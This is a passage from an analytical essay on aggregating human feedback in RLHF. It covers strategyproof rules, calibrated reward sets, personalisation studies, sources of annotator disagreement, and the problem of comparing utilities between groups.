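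A feedback rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this definition to RLHF and adds a looser version, in which misreporting can bring only a small gain. When there are two responses and no payments, a rule that meets the strict version must ignore how strongly annotators say they prefer a response, so it can't distinguish someone who would lose 4 from someone who would lose 400. If reporting a strong preference for a response made the model more likely to give it than reporting a weak one, everyone with a weak preference for it would gain by claiming a strong one.

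A strategyproof rule can still protect group B if it requires more than a bare majority. For example, the developer could keep the standard response unless at least 80% of people prefer the new one. Nobody could gain by lying, and group A, with 70% of people, would lose the vote. But 80% is the right threshold only because B's loss is four times A's gain, so the developer would need to estimate those gains and losses before the vote. The same threshold would block a new response that 70% of people loved and 30% found slightly annoying.

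Payments, such as the charges that Park and colleagues proposed, are another way to discourage people from lying about their preferences. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* describes several recent proposals for such payments, but notes that it is hard to keep workers truthful while also making the system's losses from poor decisions shrink over time. Designers can also accept small incentives to lie and try to measure them. An and Du report that in learned auctions, a computer searches for the most profitable lie, but the search can miss it and make a rule look more truthful than it is.

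Charging annotators would also favour people with more money. In the college-aid example, low-income students have the most to lose if the chatbot leaves out the Pell Grant, but they can least afford to pay for influence over its answers.

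## The view that conflicting groups should not be combined

Averaging, maximin and voting all produce one policy for everybody. When group A wants the new response and group B wants the standard one, that policy cannot satisfy both. On another view, no weights are fair in such a case, and the system should instead keep several reward functions, or adapt to each user, so that different people can get different answers.

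The two-group example shows why this view is attractive. Under a group-dependent policy like that of Brodkey and colleagues, group A can get the new response and group B the standard one, which raises average utility from 0 to 0.7. Maximin ranks this equal to giving everyone the standard response, because group B gets 0 either way, but nobody in either group has a reason to object.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. *PEBS* likewise argues that a pooled reward model may not match any individual annotator. The losses can also add up, since someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them badly in all three.

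Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's theorem, though she concedes that its formal conditions do not carry over directly to reward training. She concludes that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values. This is weaker than the claim that no weights are fair, because a defender of equal weights can agree that equal weighting expresses a value judgement and still think the judgement is right. The better argument for separation is that when a model can give different people different answers, it does not have to override any group's preferences.

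### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a standard for a set of reward functions that a developer keeps side by side. Each function has a share, and the shares add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every prompt and every pair of responses,

total share of the functions that score the first response higher = share of people who prefer the first response

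In the earlier three-response example, 55% of annotators rank the responses a, b, c and 45% rank them b, c, a. Two reward functions with those rankings and shares of 0.55 and 0.45 reproduce the vote split on every pair, while a single ranking can only give 0% or 100% for each pair.

A set containing everyone's reward function would be perfectly calibrated, but a much smaller set comes close. If a developer draws k people at random and gives each person's reward function a share of 1/k, the set works like an opinion poll of k people for any pair, with an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points, however large the population is. This proves that such small sets exist, but the developer can't use this method to build one, because nobody can observe a person's whole reward function.

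Halpern and colleagues therefore use an approximate method:

1. Record the share of annotators who chose each response, such as three out of four, instead of only the majority's choice.
2. Train a reward model to match these vote shares.
3. Subtract the current set's predictions from the vote shares, and train another reward model on the remaining errors.
4. Adjust all the functions' shares to make the squared error as small as possible, then return to step 3 until the results stop improving.

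The method doesn't need group labels or a record of who gave each judgement, but it does need several annotators per pair, which most of the InstructGPT comparisons lacked. It also can't recover the real groups, because different populations can produce the same votes. A calibrated set may therefore include a ranking that nobody holds.

### What the calibration experiments found

Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 judgements per pair. In one dataset, the judges were reward models, not people. They trained eight reward models on each dataset, starting from Meta's Llama 3 8B. On new prompts, sets of two to four reward models matched the votes better than any single function that picks a winner for each pair. The gains levelled off at about six models.

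That benchmark is easy to beat. If people split 70 to 30, always picking the majority's response gives a squared error of 0.09, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that predicts 70% has no error. The experiment therefore does not show that one reward model cannot predict disagreement. The advantage of a set of reward functions is that each can be used to train a different policy, whereas training on one score pushes a policy towards one answer.

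Halpern and colleagues did not train those policies. Instead, they had each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed. But the sample answers in the paper differ mostly in tone and emphasis. On whether the Bible is based on facts, all five top-ranked answers were cautious and neutral. It is unclear whether the method can separate opposing values in addition to styles.

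They also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. This guards against extreme views, but it can also remove the views of small minorities. If 3% of people want the opposite of everyone else, their reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 97% of the time, compared with 3% for the majority's function. A developer can't determine from disagreement alone whether that 3% is dangerous or merely unusual.

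### Calibration in the two-group example

If everyone chooses without error, a calibrated set for the two groups contains A's reward function with a share of 0.7 and B's with 0.3. If people choose as in the Bradley–Terry model, the vote is 51.7 to 48.3, and the shares follow the vote instead of the groups' sizes. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use such a set. The table assumes shares of 0.7 and 0.3.

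| Use of the set | What users get | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a function at random for each request | The new response 70% of the time, whoever asks | −0.35 |
| Pick the function that suits the user | A gets the new response, B the standard one | 0.7 |
| Show both answers, or merge them | Both | Depends on whether readers can ignore the one they dislike |

A random draw gives the same result as proportional outcomes from one policy and is worse on average than always giving the standard response. Showing both answers works for a list of suggestions but fails in the college-aid example, because it tells readers about the Pell Grant even if they would rather not hear about it. Getting the full gain requires knowing what each user wants.

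### Learning what one user wants

A personalised reward model scores a response for a particular user. As *PerSPL* (2026) points out, a model of the whole population can learn from everyone's judgements, but a personalised one has to learn about each user from the few judgements that user has made. Developers usually deal with this shortage by sharing part of the model between users. In one approach from Park and colleagues, all users share learned features of responses, and each user has their own weights on those features. In another, users with similar preferences share a reward model. Dividing users into smaller groups avoids treating different people alike, but it leaves less data for each estimate.

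The amount of data researchers use varies widely. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 60% accuracy with one comparison per user, 65% with two, and about 73% with three or four. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used a dataset of Reddit summaries, with 100 or 150 comparisons for each known user and 50 for each new one. These figures come from different tasks and methods, so they do not establish a minimum.

The best test with real people found only a small benefit from personalisation. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often participants preferred each model's first response.

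| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on pooled PRISM data, with a learned profile for each user | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled PRISM data only | 28.5% |
| Generic model | 22.0% |
| Generic model with a written description of the user | 17.7% |

After longer conversations, participants rated the personalised model 5.8 points higher than the generic model on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the generic model. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a varied group of people, which counts against the claim that pooling serves nobody well. Changing preferences probably do not explain the small benefit of personalisation, because 92% of participants agreed that their statements from two years earlier still described what they wanted.

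One of the four conversations was about a topic that people in the participant's community disagree about. If personalisation mattered most where values conflict, it should have helped more in that conversation, but the models' relative ratings did not differ significantly between topics. The experiment used small models and averaged over all participants, so it could have missed a large benefit for a few of them.

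### A simulation with 60 raters

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* compares pooling raters' feedback with separating it, using 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers, and one technical or formal answers. The raters supplied 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. One method fitted a single reward model to all the comparisons. The other sorted them into three clusters, without using the raters' true groups, and fitted a reward model to each. The table shows how often the models predicted the raters' choices.

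| | Single reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| First group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second group | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The paper concludes that averaging lets majorities dominate minorities, but its three groups were the same size. The single model also did worse than a coin toss, so it is a poor stand-in for ordinary pooled training.

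The smaller gap is also weak evidence. The test used a quarter of the raters, or 15 people, and about 240 comparisons, roughly 80 per group. Each group's figure therefore has a standard error of at least 5 percentage points, so chance could explain the 6.3-point fall in the gap. The group that the single model served best became the worst served after separation.

The overall improvement is too large to dismiss as chance, but the experiment tested simple preferences about length and style and did not train a policy. Simulated raters can also differ from real ones. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o played each participant and read their actual conversations, but it picked the same favourite model as the participant only 40% of the time. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

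### Decisions that users have to share

Even supporters of personalisation want to limit it. Gârbacea would let users set style, tone and level of detail, and would allow adaptation on value-laden topics with safeguards. She would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms third parties the same for everyone. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) similarly propose that users personalise models within limits set by governments and organisations, though they acknowledge that these limits are hard to define. People disagree about the limits too, so whoever sets them must decide how much weight to give each side's views.

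**Refusals.** If users can choose among several reward functions, a determined user can get anything the most permissive one allows. Picking a function at random for each request is little better. If the functions that allow a dangerous answer have a combined share of 10%, someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it at least once. Halpern and colleagues accept that calibration may not suit highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

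**Effects on third parties.** Using separate reward models removes the conflict between users only when each response affects nobody but its reader. For example, a landlord who asks for an eviction letter may be pleased with a harsh one, and a reward model fitted to the landlord gives weight to the tenant's interests only as far as the landlord cares about them.

A personalised system has little information about a new user, so it needs a default. The model in PRISM-X uses a generic profile for unknown users, trained with the ordinary DPO loss on everyone's comparisons. New users therefore get the pooled result, including its implicit weighting of groups.

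A calibrated set of reward functions takes its shares from the annotators, so a pool of 85 people from group A and 15 from group B gives A's function a share of 0.85 if no annotator makes mistakes. The developer still has to choose a target population and correct the sample to match it. Combining can also return at a later stage, as when *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* learns a reward function for each annotator and then uses those functions as potential members of a jury.

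Adapting to users has its own risks. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) warns that a profile that helps a model give a user suitable advice could also help someone persuade that user. Some early evidence about effects on behaviour comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people sought relationship advice from models over five days. Repeated use explained most of the change in how close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it. Personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information, but five days is too short to reveal lasting harm.

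### How far separation shrinks the problem

Separation can be worthwhile even if some decisions still need weights. If a new user is equally likely to be any member of the population, the chance that they belong to A is 0.7. The system should then give the standard response, because 0.7 is below 0.8, the same threshold that applied to A's weight.

Suppose the system first lets the user choose between the two responses on a similar question. Members of A pick the new response 73.1% of the time and members of B 1.8% of the time, so picking it multiplies the odds that the user belongs to A by about 41. The chance that the user belongs to A rises from 70% to 99% if they pick the new response and falls to 39% if they pick the standard one. The system should therefore give each user the kind of response they picked. Average utility becomes 0.49, which is 70% of the gain from knowing everyone's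 group.

This rule is also much less sensitive to the groups' sizes. It remains the best for any share of A between about 9% and 94%, whereas the best single response changes when A's share crosses 80%. In cases like this, one answer from the user determines most of what the developer would otherwise have to decide by weighting the groups.

The example favours separation because the groups' choices are so different and each response affects only its reader. PRISM-X suggests that everyday differences are harder to learn or matter less. Better information about users does not help the tenant in the eviction case or settle which dangerous requests a developer should refuse. Separation therefore removes many disagreements about style and personal advice, but leaves some of the disagreements with the highest stakes.

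## Whether disagreement is error or a difference in values

Supporters and critics of reliability weights make different assumptions about why annotators disagree. Giving dissenters less weight brings the model closer to what everyone wants if their labels are usually mistakes. But if those labels usually reflect what the dissenters prefer, the weights penalize people for being outnumbered, as happened to group B when annotators were judged by their agreement with others.

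The other views also depend on whether disagreement is error or a difference in values. Counting everyone equally, putting the worst-served group first and giving each group its own model all rest on the assumption that labels record preferences, so none of these views gives a developer a reason to give weight to a label chosen at random.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of human judgments on pairs of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this measure, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

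The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the responses | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
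| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| A refusal because the model says it lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not annotator error. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. If an annotator chose the shorter of two responses, the responses alone can't show whether the annotator prefers brevity or clicked carelessly. The list of causes also has no category for carelessness, so the method could not have attributed any disagreement to it.

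The strength of the annotators' preferences is better evidence. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. If these pairs were close calls, annotators would mostly have reported slight preferences. Random clicking could still explain some of these disagreements.

Even where the disagreement is real, much of it is about length and layout, which developers can often settle by letting users choose. The refusal categories are more likely to involve moral disagreement, but they are common only in MultiPref.

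The study also found that reward models score two responses almost as far apart when annotators are sharply divided as when they agree on which is better. For one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, the gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were sharply divided, and 0.86 when most saw a tie.

Small differences in Bradley–Terry scores did not identify the pairs of responses that annotators disagreed on, although the model can in principle represent a split vote that way. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they had learned from majority labels or from every annotator's label. A model that predicted both an average score and a spread for each response detected disagreement better, though still weakly, with 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2,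 and was just as accurate at predicting choices. A developer therefore can't rely on an ordinary reward model to show where people disagree, let alone why.

### Answers that change when people are asked again

Two people who give different labels may each have a firm view, or neither may have one. Asking them again is one way to find out. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same questions at different times were only weakly related on several political issues.

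Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should check whether labels record preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort annotators' answers into four types and apply these types to 44 cases from the PRISM dataset. In each case, one person had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

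| Type | Source of the answer | Example and scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
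| Measurement artifact | The task is faulty or the person misreads it | A response that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it, using methods that allow for disagreement |

The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these counts do not show that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on content. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about, so the finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from the definition. PRISM participants could also see several models' responses at once, so a greeting's score may have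 depended on the other responses shown.

It is less clear how common such instability is. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items, each pair scored by the same person, and found that the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. But they also report an average gap of 23.7 points and a median inconsistency rate of 56% per annotator, which are hard to reconcile with the 20% figure.

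Their second test examined whether wording affected ratings. It used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In 71% of 281 repeated judgements, the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

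The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency is biased towards permissive answers rather than random. But the rating scale might produce the same pattern. Someone who rates every dangerous request close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. In that case, the filter would remove people partly for holding moderate views. A developer who filters for consistency may therefore make the model stricter without deciding to.

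The paper also used a statistical model to separate how much inconsistency varied between annotators from how much it varied between themes. Adding demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits to the model barely reduced either kind of variation, so a developer could not use these traits to screen out inconsistent people. Because the model analysed inconsistency rather than the ratings themselves, it does not show how much of the disagreement between people would disappear if each person answered consistently.

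Ghafouri and colleagues tested repeated and reworded items, mainly in existing data. They only propose the treatments in the table and two further checks, for response-order effects and for consistency across related questions. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels would improve a reward model. They answer the objection that annotators were simply not paying attention by reporting that inconsistencies varied with wording and content and remained among people who passed attention checks.

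People who score individual responses erratically may still have stable preferences. The follow-up to PRISM suggests that they may know in general what they want from a chatbot and keep wanting it for years.

### Group differences among 1,095 participants

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared groups directly and then tested the effects of keeping their disagreement or removing it by voting. It recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and a model without safety filters wrote the responses, so the material was more provocative than in ordinary chatbot use. The 1,761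 responses had about three raters each, and raters differed by at least one point on a five-point scale in 85% of cases.

The paper states that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, meaning that the odds of a man giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower after adjusting for his other characteristics. The last column below gives the chance that a member of the first group would agree with a description if a member of the comparison group had a 50% chance of agreeing.

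| Group | Compared with | Description | Change in odds | Chance, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | +28% | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | +58% | 61% |
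| Ages 51 to 60 | Ages 18 to 30 | Helpful | −41% | 37% |

Only these seven of the 70 effects the paper tested were significant. Chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5% threshold, but several of the seven are probably too strong to be due to chance. Living in Germany instead of the United States had no significant effect on any of the five ratings.

The gender difference is evidence of a group pattern, but it explains very little of the disagreement. If half the women and 45% of the men call a response toxic, gender accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in their answers. People in the same group also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, and was 0.38 among both men and women.

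The regression can miss some group differences and exaggerate the importance of others. If men find one response more toxic than women do and another less toxic, the two differences cancel out in the average. If men rate every response slightly lower than women do, the regression shows a difference, but both groups still rank the responses in the same order, so the developer has no conflict to resolve.

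The study also cannot separate individual views from carelessness, because it has no repeat ratings. Two women who disagree about a response may have different standards, or one of them may have been inattentive.

### What changed in the trained models

Ali and colleagues used the ratings to train seven open models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses from 0 to 1 for toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

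All three differences were statistically significant across the seven models, but the models all learned from the same participants. Their agreement therefore does not show that a new sample of people would produce the same differences. GPT-4o-mini also applied its own standard of toxicity to every model, so its scores do not show whether women would prefer the model trained on women's ratings.

In another experiment, the researchers handled disagreement in five ways. The table shows how much each reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

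| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including minority views makes models safer. But averaging, which like majority voting reduces several opinions to one, did almost as well as keeping every rating. Someone who thought disagreement was pure error would also recommend averaging, because random errors partly cancel out.

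Majority voting may have done badly because it wasted data. With about three raters and five possible ratings, the raters will often all give different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. This would explain why voting did little better than using one person's rating. Requiring full agreement wasted even more data, since raters agreed on only about 15% of responses. The experiment is good evidence against discarding ratings, but it does not show whether the discarded ratings expressed different values.

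Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers converted the same ratings to yes or no and dropped the neutral ones. When they trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization, which rewards responses that score above the average of a sampled batch, reduced it by only 0.020. The training method therefore affected toxicity more than whether the ratings came from men or women.

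### The case for keeping disagreement

Some researchers would keep disagreement in the data even if it did not improve a model's scores. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, use the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement between annotators. They say researchers first treated it as noise and later as a signal that could improve performance. They want developers to treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the plurality of human values.

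In one example from a test of logical inference, a hundred annotators read that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. 82 said yes, 17 said the first statement didn't settle the matter, and one said it contradicted the second. A majority vote discards all 18 minority labels. The single contradiction looks more like a slip, but the 17 had a sensible reason, since electronics could be an exception to the general pattern.

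Xu and colleagues recommend that developers choose annotators as carefully as survey researchers choose respondents, publish each annotator's labels, and collect ratings and demonstrations as well as comparisons. When a system has to make one decision, they suggest recording the dissenting views alongside it, as courts do. These are good proposals even for someone who thinks much disagreement is error, because nobody can check what the minority meant once a developer has kept only the majority label.

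Some labels are plainly careless. In the study by Ali and colleagues, about a quarter of the people recruited failed attention checks, finished too quickly or gave suspicious patterns of answers. Keeping their labels would not represent anyone's values. Xu and colleagues accept that inattention, misunderstood instructions and faulty interfaces cause real errors, which developers should reduce. They also concede that such errors are hard to separate from legitimate variation, even when annotators explain their answers.

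Zhang and colleagues place fewer than a quarter of contested preferences in a category for errors in the chatbot's responses. Some annotators may have missed these errors, and others may have thought them unimportant. The figure does not measure how many annotators were careless, so using it to claim that fewer than a quarter of contested preferences are pure annotation error goes too far.

It is more plausible that people's views are worth recording, including views that few others share, than that disagreement is valuable in itself. Taken literally, the second claim is hard to defend, because a vague question produces more disagreement than a clear one without being a better question. If people's views are worth recording, a developer has a strong reason to keep a considered minority answer and no reason to keep a random one.

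### A test based on repeated questions

A developer can separate much of the error from the rest by asking the same people again. Suppose person i chooses the new response with probability pᵢ, and the overall share of choices for it is p. The variation in the answers then has three parts:

p × (1 − p) = average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) + variation of pᵢ within groups + variation between group averages

Variation in people's answers has three parts: variation within each person, lasting differences between members of the same group, and differences between groups. If people answer the same question twice and their two answers are independent, the first part equals half the rate at which they switch answers.

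In the two-group example, 28.6% of people would switch. Within-person variation is half of that, 0.143, which is 57% of the total variation of 0.250. The other 43% is between the groups. In the earlier population, where everyone valued the new response at +0.07, half the people would switch and all the variation would be within people.

Having annotators label the same pairs twice also corrects the unfair weights that B's annotators got when accuracy was measured against the majority vote. If everyone mislabels 5% of pairs by accident, as in that example, annotators in both groups repeat their own answers with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. People who clicked at random would repeat theirs only half the time. The developer therefore has no reason to reduce B's weight, so B keeps its 30%.

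With numerical ratings, the developer can apply a reliability weight to only the part that fails to repeat. Let P be the variance of lasting differences between members of a group, and Eᵢ the variance of the error in person i's ratings. Half the average squared gap between a person's repeated ratings estimates Eᵢ. If each person's rating of a response is a measurement of the group's average, the most precise weights are proportional to

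1 / (P + Eᵢ)

Suppose a careful annotator has an error variance of 100, a careless one has 900, and P is 400. If the developer ignored P, the careful annotator would get nine times as much weight as the careless one. Including P reduces the ratio to 1,300/500, or 2.6, because when people really differ, one person's view is a poor guide to the group's average, however carefully they report it. After weighting people within each group, the developer should rescale the weights to keep the groups' totals at 0.7 and 0.3, or whatever shares the developer has chosen on other grounds.

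Even these weights can shift the result if more consistent raters tend to hold a particular opinion, as they did in PluriHarms. In that case, the developer should count people equally within each group and reduce error by collecting more ratings.

### What data would settle the question

People who change their answer when shown the same pair again may be careless, or they may have only a weak preference. In the two-group example, members of A would give the same answer twice only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for B, because A's preference is weaker. To distinguish weak preference from carelessness, the developer also needs pairs in which one response is obviously better. Someone who answers those pairs consistently but switches on a close pair probably has little preference between its two responses.

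An annotator may make the same error every time, such as missing a particular false statement or taking "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks cannot detect such differences in interpretation. Questions with known answers can reveal the factual mistakes, and annotators' short written reasons can help with the misunderstandings.

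To find out why people disagree in a particular dataset, a developer would need:

1. an identifier for each annotator, and information about the groups or attitudes that might matter;
2. several annotators from each group for every pair in the test;
3. repeats of some pairs after a few days, with the order of the responses reversed in some of them;
4. reworded versions of some questions, plus some with known or obvious answers;
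5. a "no preference" option, and brief reasons for a sample of the answers.

Repeating a small part of the dataset is enough to compare groups well, but too imprecise for setting fine weights on individuals. If 30 members of group B each repeat ten pairs and the true repeat rate is 90.5%, their combined rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. For one person with ten repeats, the standard error is about 9 points.

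| Pattern in the answers | Likely explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| People fail to repeat even obvious answers | Carelessness | Give their labels less weight or drop them |
| People repeat obvious answers but switch on a close pair | Little preference between the responses | Treat the pair as nearly tied and leave their weight alone |
| Answers change only with the wording | Judgements formed on the spot | Improve the question or average over several wordings |
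| Answers repeat, but people differ as much within groups as between them | Individual taste | Let users choose, or average over people |
| Answers repeat and groups differ | Different values, or different readings of the task | Check the reasons, then choose group weights if the values differ |

None of these studies' datasets was designed to provide all of this. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair, and Ali and colleagues recorded people's backgrounds, but their analyses do not use repeat answers from the same person. PRISM has detailed profiles and some repeats, but only because participants happened to send the same messages again. The evidence therefore shows that careless answers, unstable judgements and lasting group differences all occur, but not how much of the disagreement each causes.

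## Whether strength of preference can be compared between groups

Suppose a developer has repeated enough questions to be sure that groups A and B want different responses. To average their utilities, the developer must still assume that B's loss of 4 is four times as large as A's gain of 1. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes Kenneth Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" and contrasts it with Harsanyi's belief that people's utilities can be compared and added. The dispute matters for group weights because a weight multiplies a group's utilities, so its effect depends on their scale.

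### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons also can't determine the scale of the scores, because the rationality parameter β and the reward enter the formula only as a product. In effect, each group's scores are measured in units that depend on the noise in its own answers.

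B's score of −4 could therefore mean that its members would lose 4 and have a β of 1, or that they would lose 1 and have a β of 4. In the second case the average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4, so the new response is better, and the developer would have mistaken a group that answers more consistently for one that cares more. The standard response has the higher average only if each member of B loses more than 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so the result changes even if B's β is only slightly more than 4/2.33 = 1.71 times A's.

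Only the relative scale of the groups' utilities matters. *The Sign Estimator* points out that, for linear utilities, multiplying every utility by the same number leaves the set of possible policies unchanged, because the developer can adjust the drift penalty to match. Dividing only B's utilities by ten has the same effect on the ranking as changing the weights on A and B from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.96 and 0.04. Two developers could therefore favour the same response even though one claims to give B 30% of the weight and the other claims to give it 4%.

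The table applies two changes to B's utilities. Neither affects B's choices, as long as β rises tenfold when the utilities shrink.

| B's utilities | Average utility of the new response minus the standard one | Maximin picks | Majority vote picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | −0.5 | Standard | New |
| Divided by ten | +0.58 | Standard | New |
| 5 added to each | −0.5 | New | New |

In the last row, the standard response is worth 0 to group A and 5 to group B, while the new one is worth 1 to both. Group A is now the worse served under the standard response, so maximin switches to the new one, which raises the lowest value from 0 to 1.

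### The argument that only weighted sums are well defined

Shirali and colleagues turn the first of these gaps in the data into an argument for averaging. Let f be a rule that takes the groups' rewards for a response and returns one combined score. They argue that if f is to give the same result for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons, it must be a weighted sum of the rewards, plus a constant. In outline, with r₁ and r₂ as the lists of group rewards for two responses:

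1. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of its choice probabilities. If c is a list of such constants, one per group, the data cannot distinguish r₁ and r₂ from r₁ + c and r₂ + c.
2. Training should therefore produce the same policy in both cases. With a drift penalty, the policy's odds between two responses depend on the difference between their combined scores, so f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) must be the same for every c.
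3. Choosing c = −r₁ shows that this difference depends only on r₂ − r₁. Call it ψ(r₂ − r₁).
4. Making two changes one after the other then gives ψ(r + s) = ψ(r) + ψ(s). If f is continuous, only weighted sums have this property.

The formal statement is weaker than step 2 because it requires only the same ranking of responses. Any increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, would also meet that requirement. But Shirali and colleagues describe their aim as a problem whose optimal policy is the same for all rewards that fit the data, and the conclusion follows from this stronger requirement.

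The result excludes maximin, as the last row of the table shows. It also excludes ranking responses by the product of the groups' utilities. If one response is worth 1 to A and 5 to B, and another is worth 2 to each, the products are 5 and 4. Adding 5 to B's utilities changes the products to 10 and 14, which reverses the ranking.

However, the proof assumes that every group's choices follow the same known curve, which amounts to assuming a common β. Without that assumption, the same reasoning rules out the average too. If two groups want opposite responses and both have positive weights, multiplying one group's utilities by a large enough number reverses the ranking. The only weighted sums not ruled out are those that put all the weight on a single group. The proposition therefore rules out maximin because comparisons do not reveal a common zero, but allows the average by assuming a common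 unit, which comparisons do not reveal either.

An egalitarian can also reply that if the data don't show who is worst off, that is a reason to collect other data. If it matters morally who is worst off, it matters even when annotators have only been asked which of two responses they prefer.

### Measuring shortfalls from each group's best policy

The proposition covers only rules that score a response from the groups' rewards for that response alone. Shirali and colleagues note that it does not cover Borda count, which also uses the rewards of other responses. An egalitarian rule can avoid the proposition in the same way. Instead of raising the lowest reward, a developer can find the best policy for each group by itself, measure how far the shared policy falls short of it, and minimize the largest shortfall.

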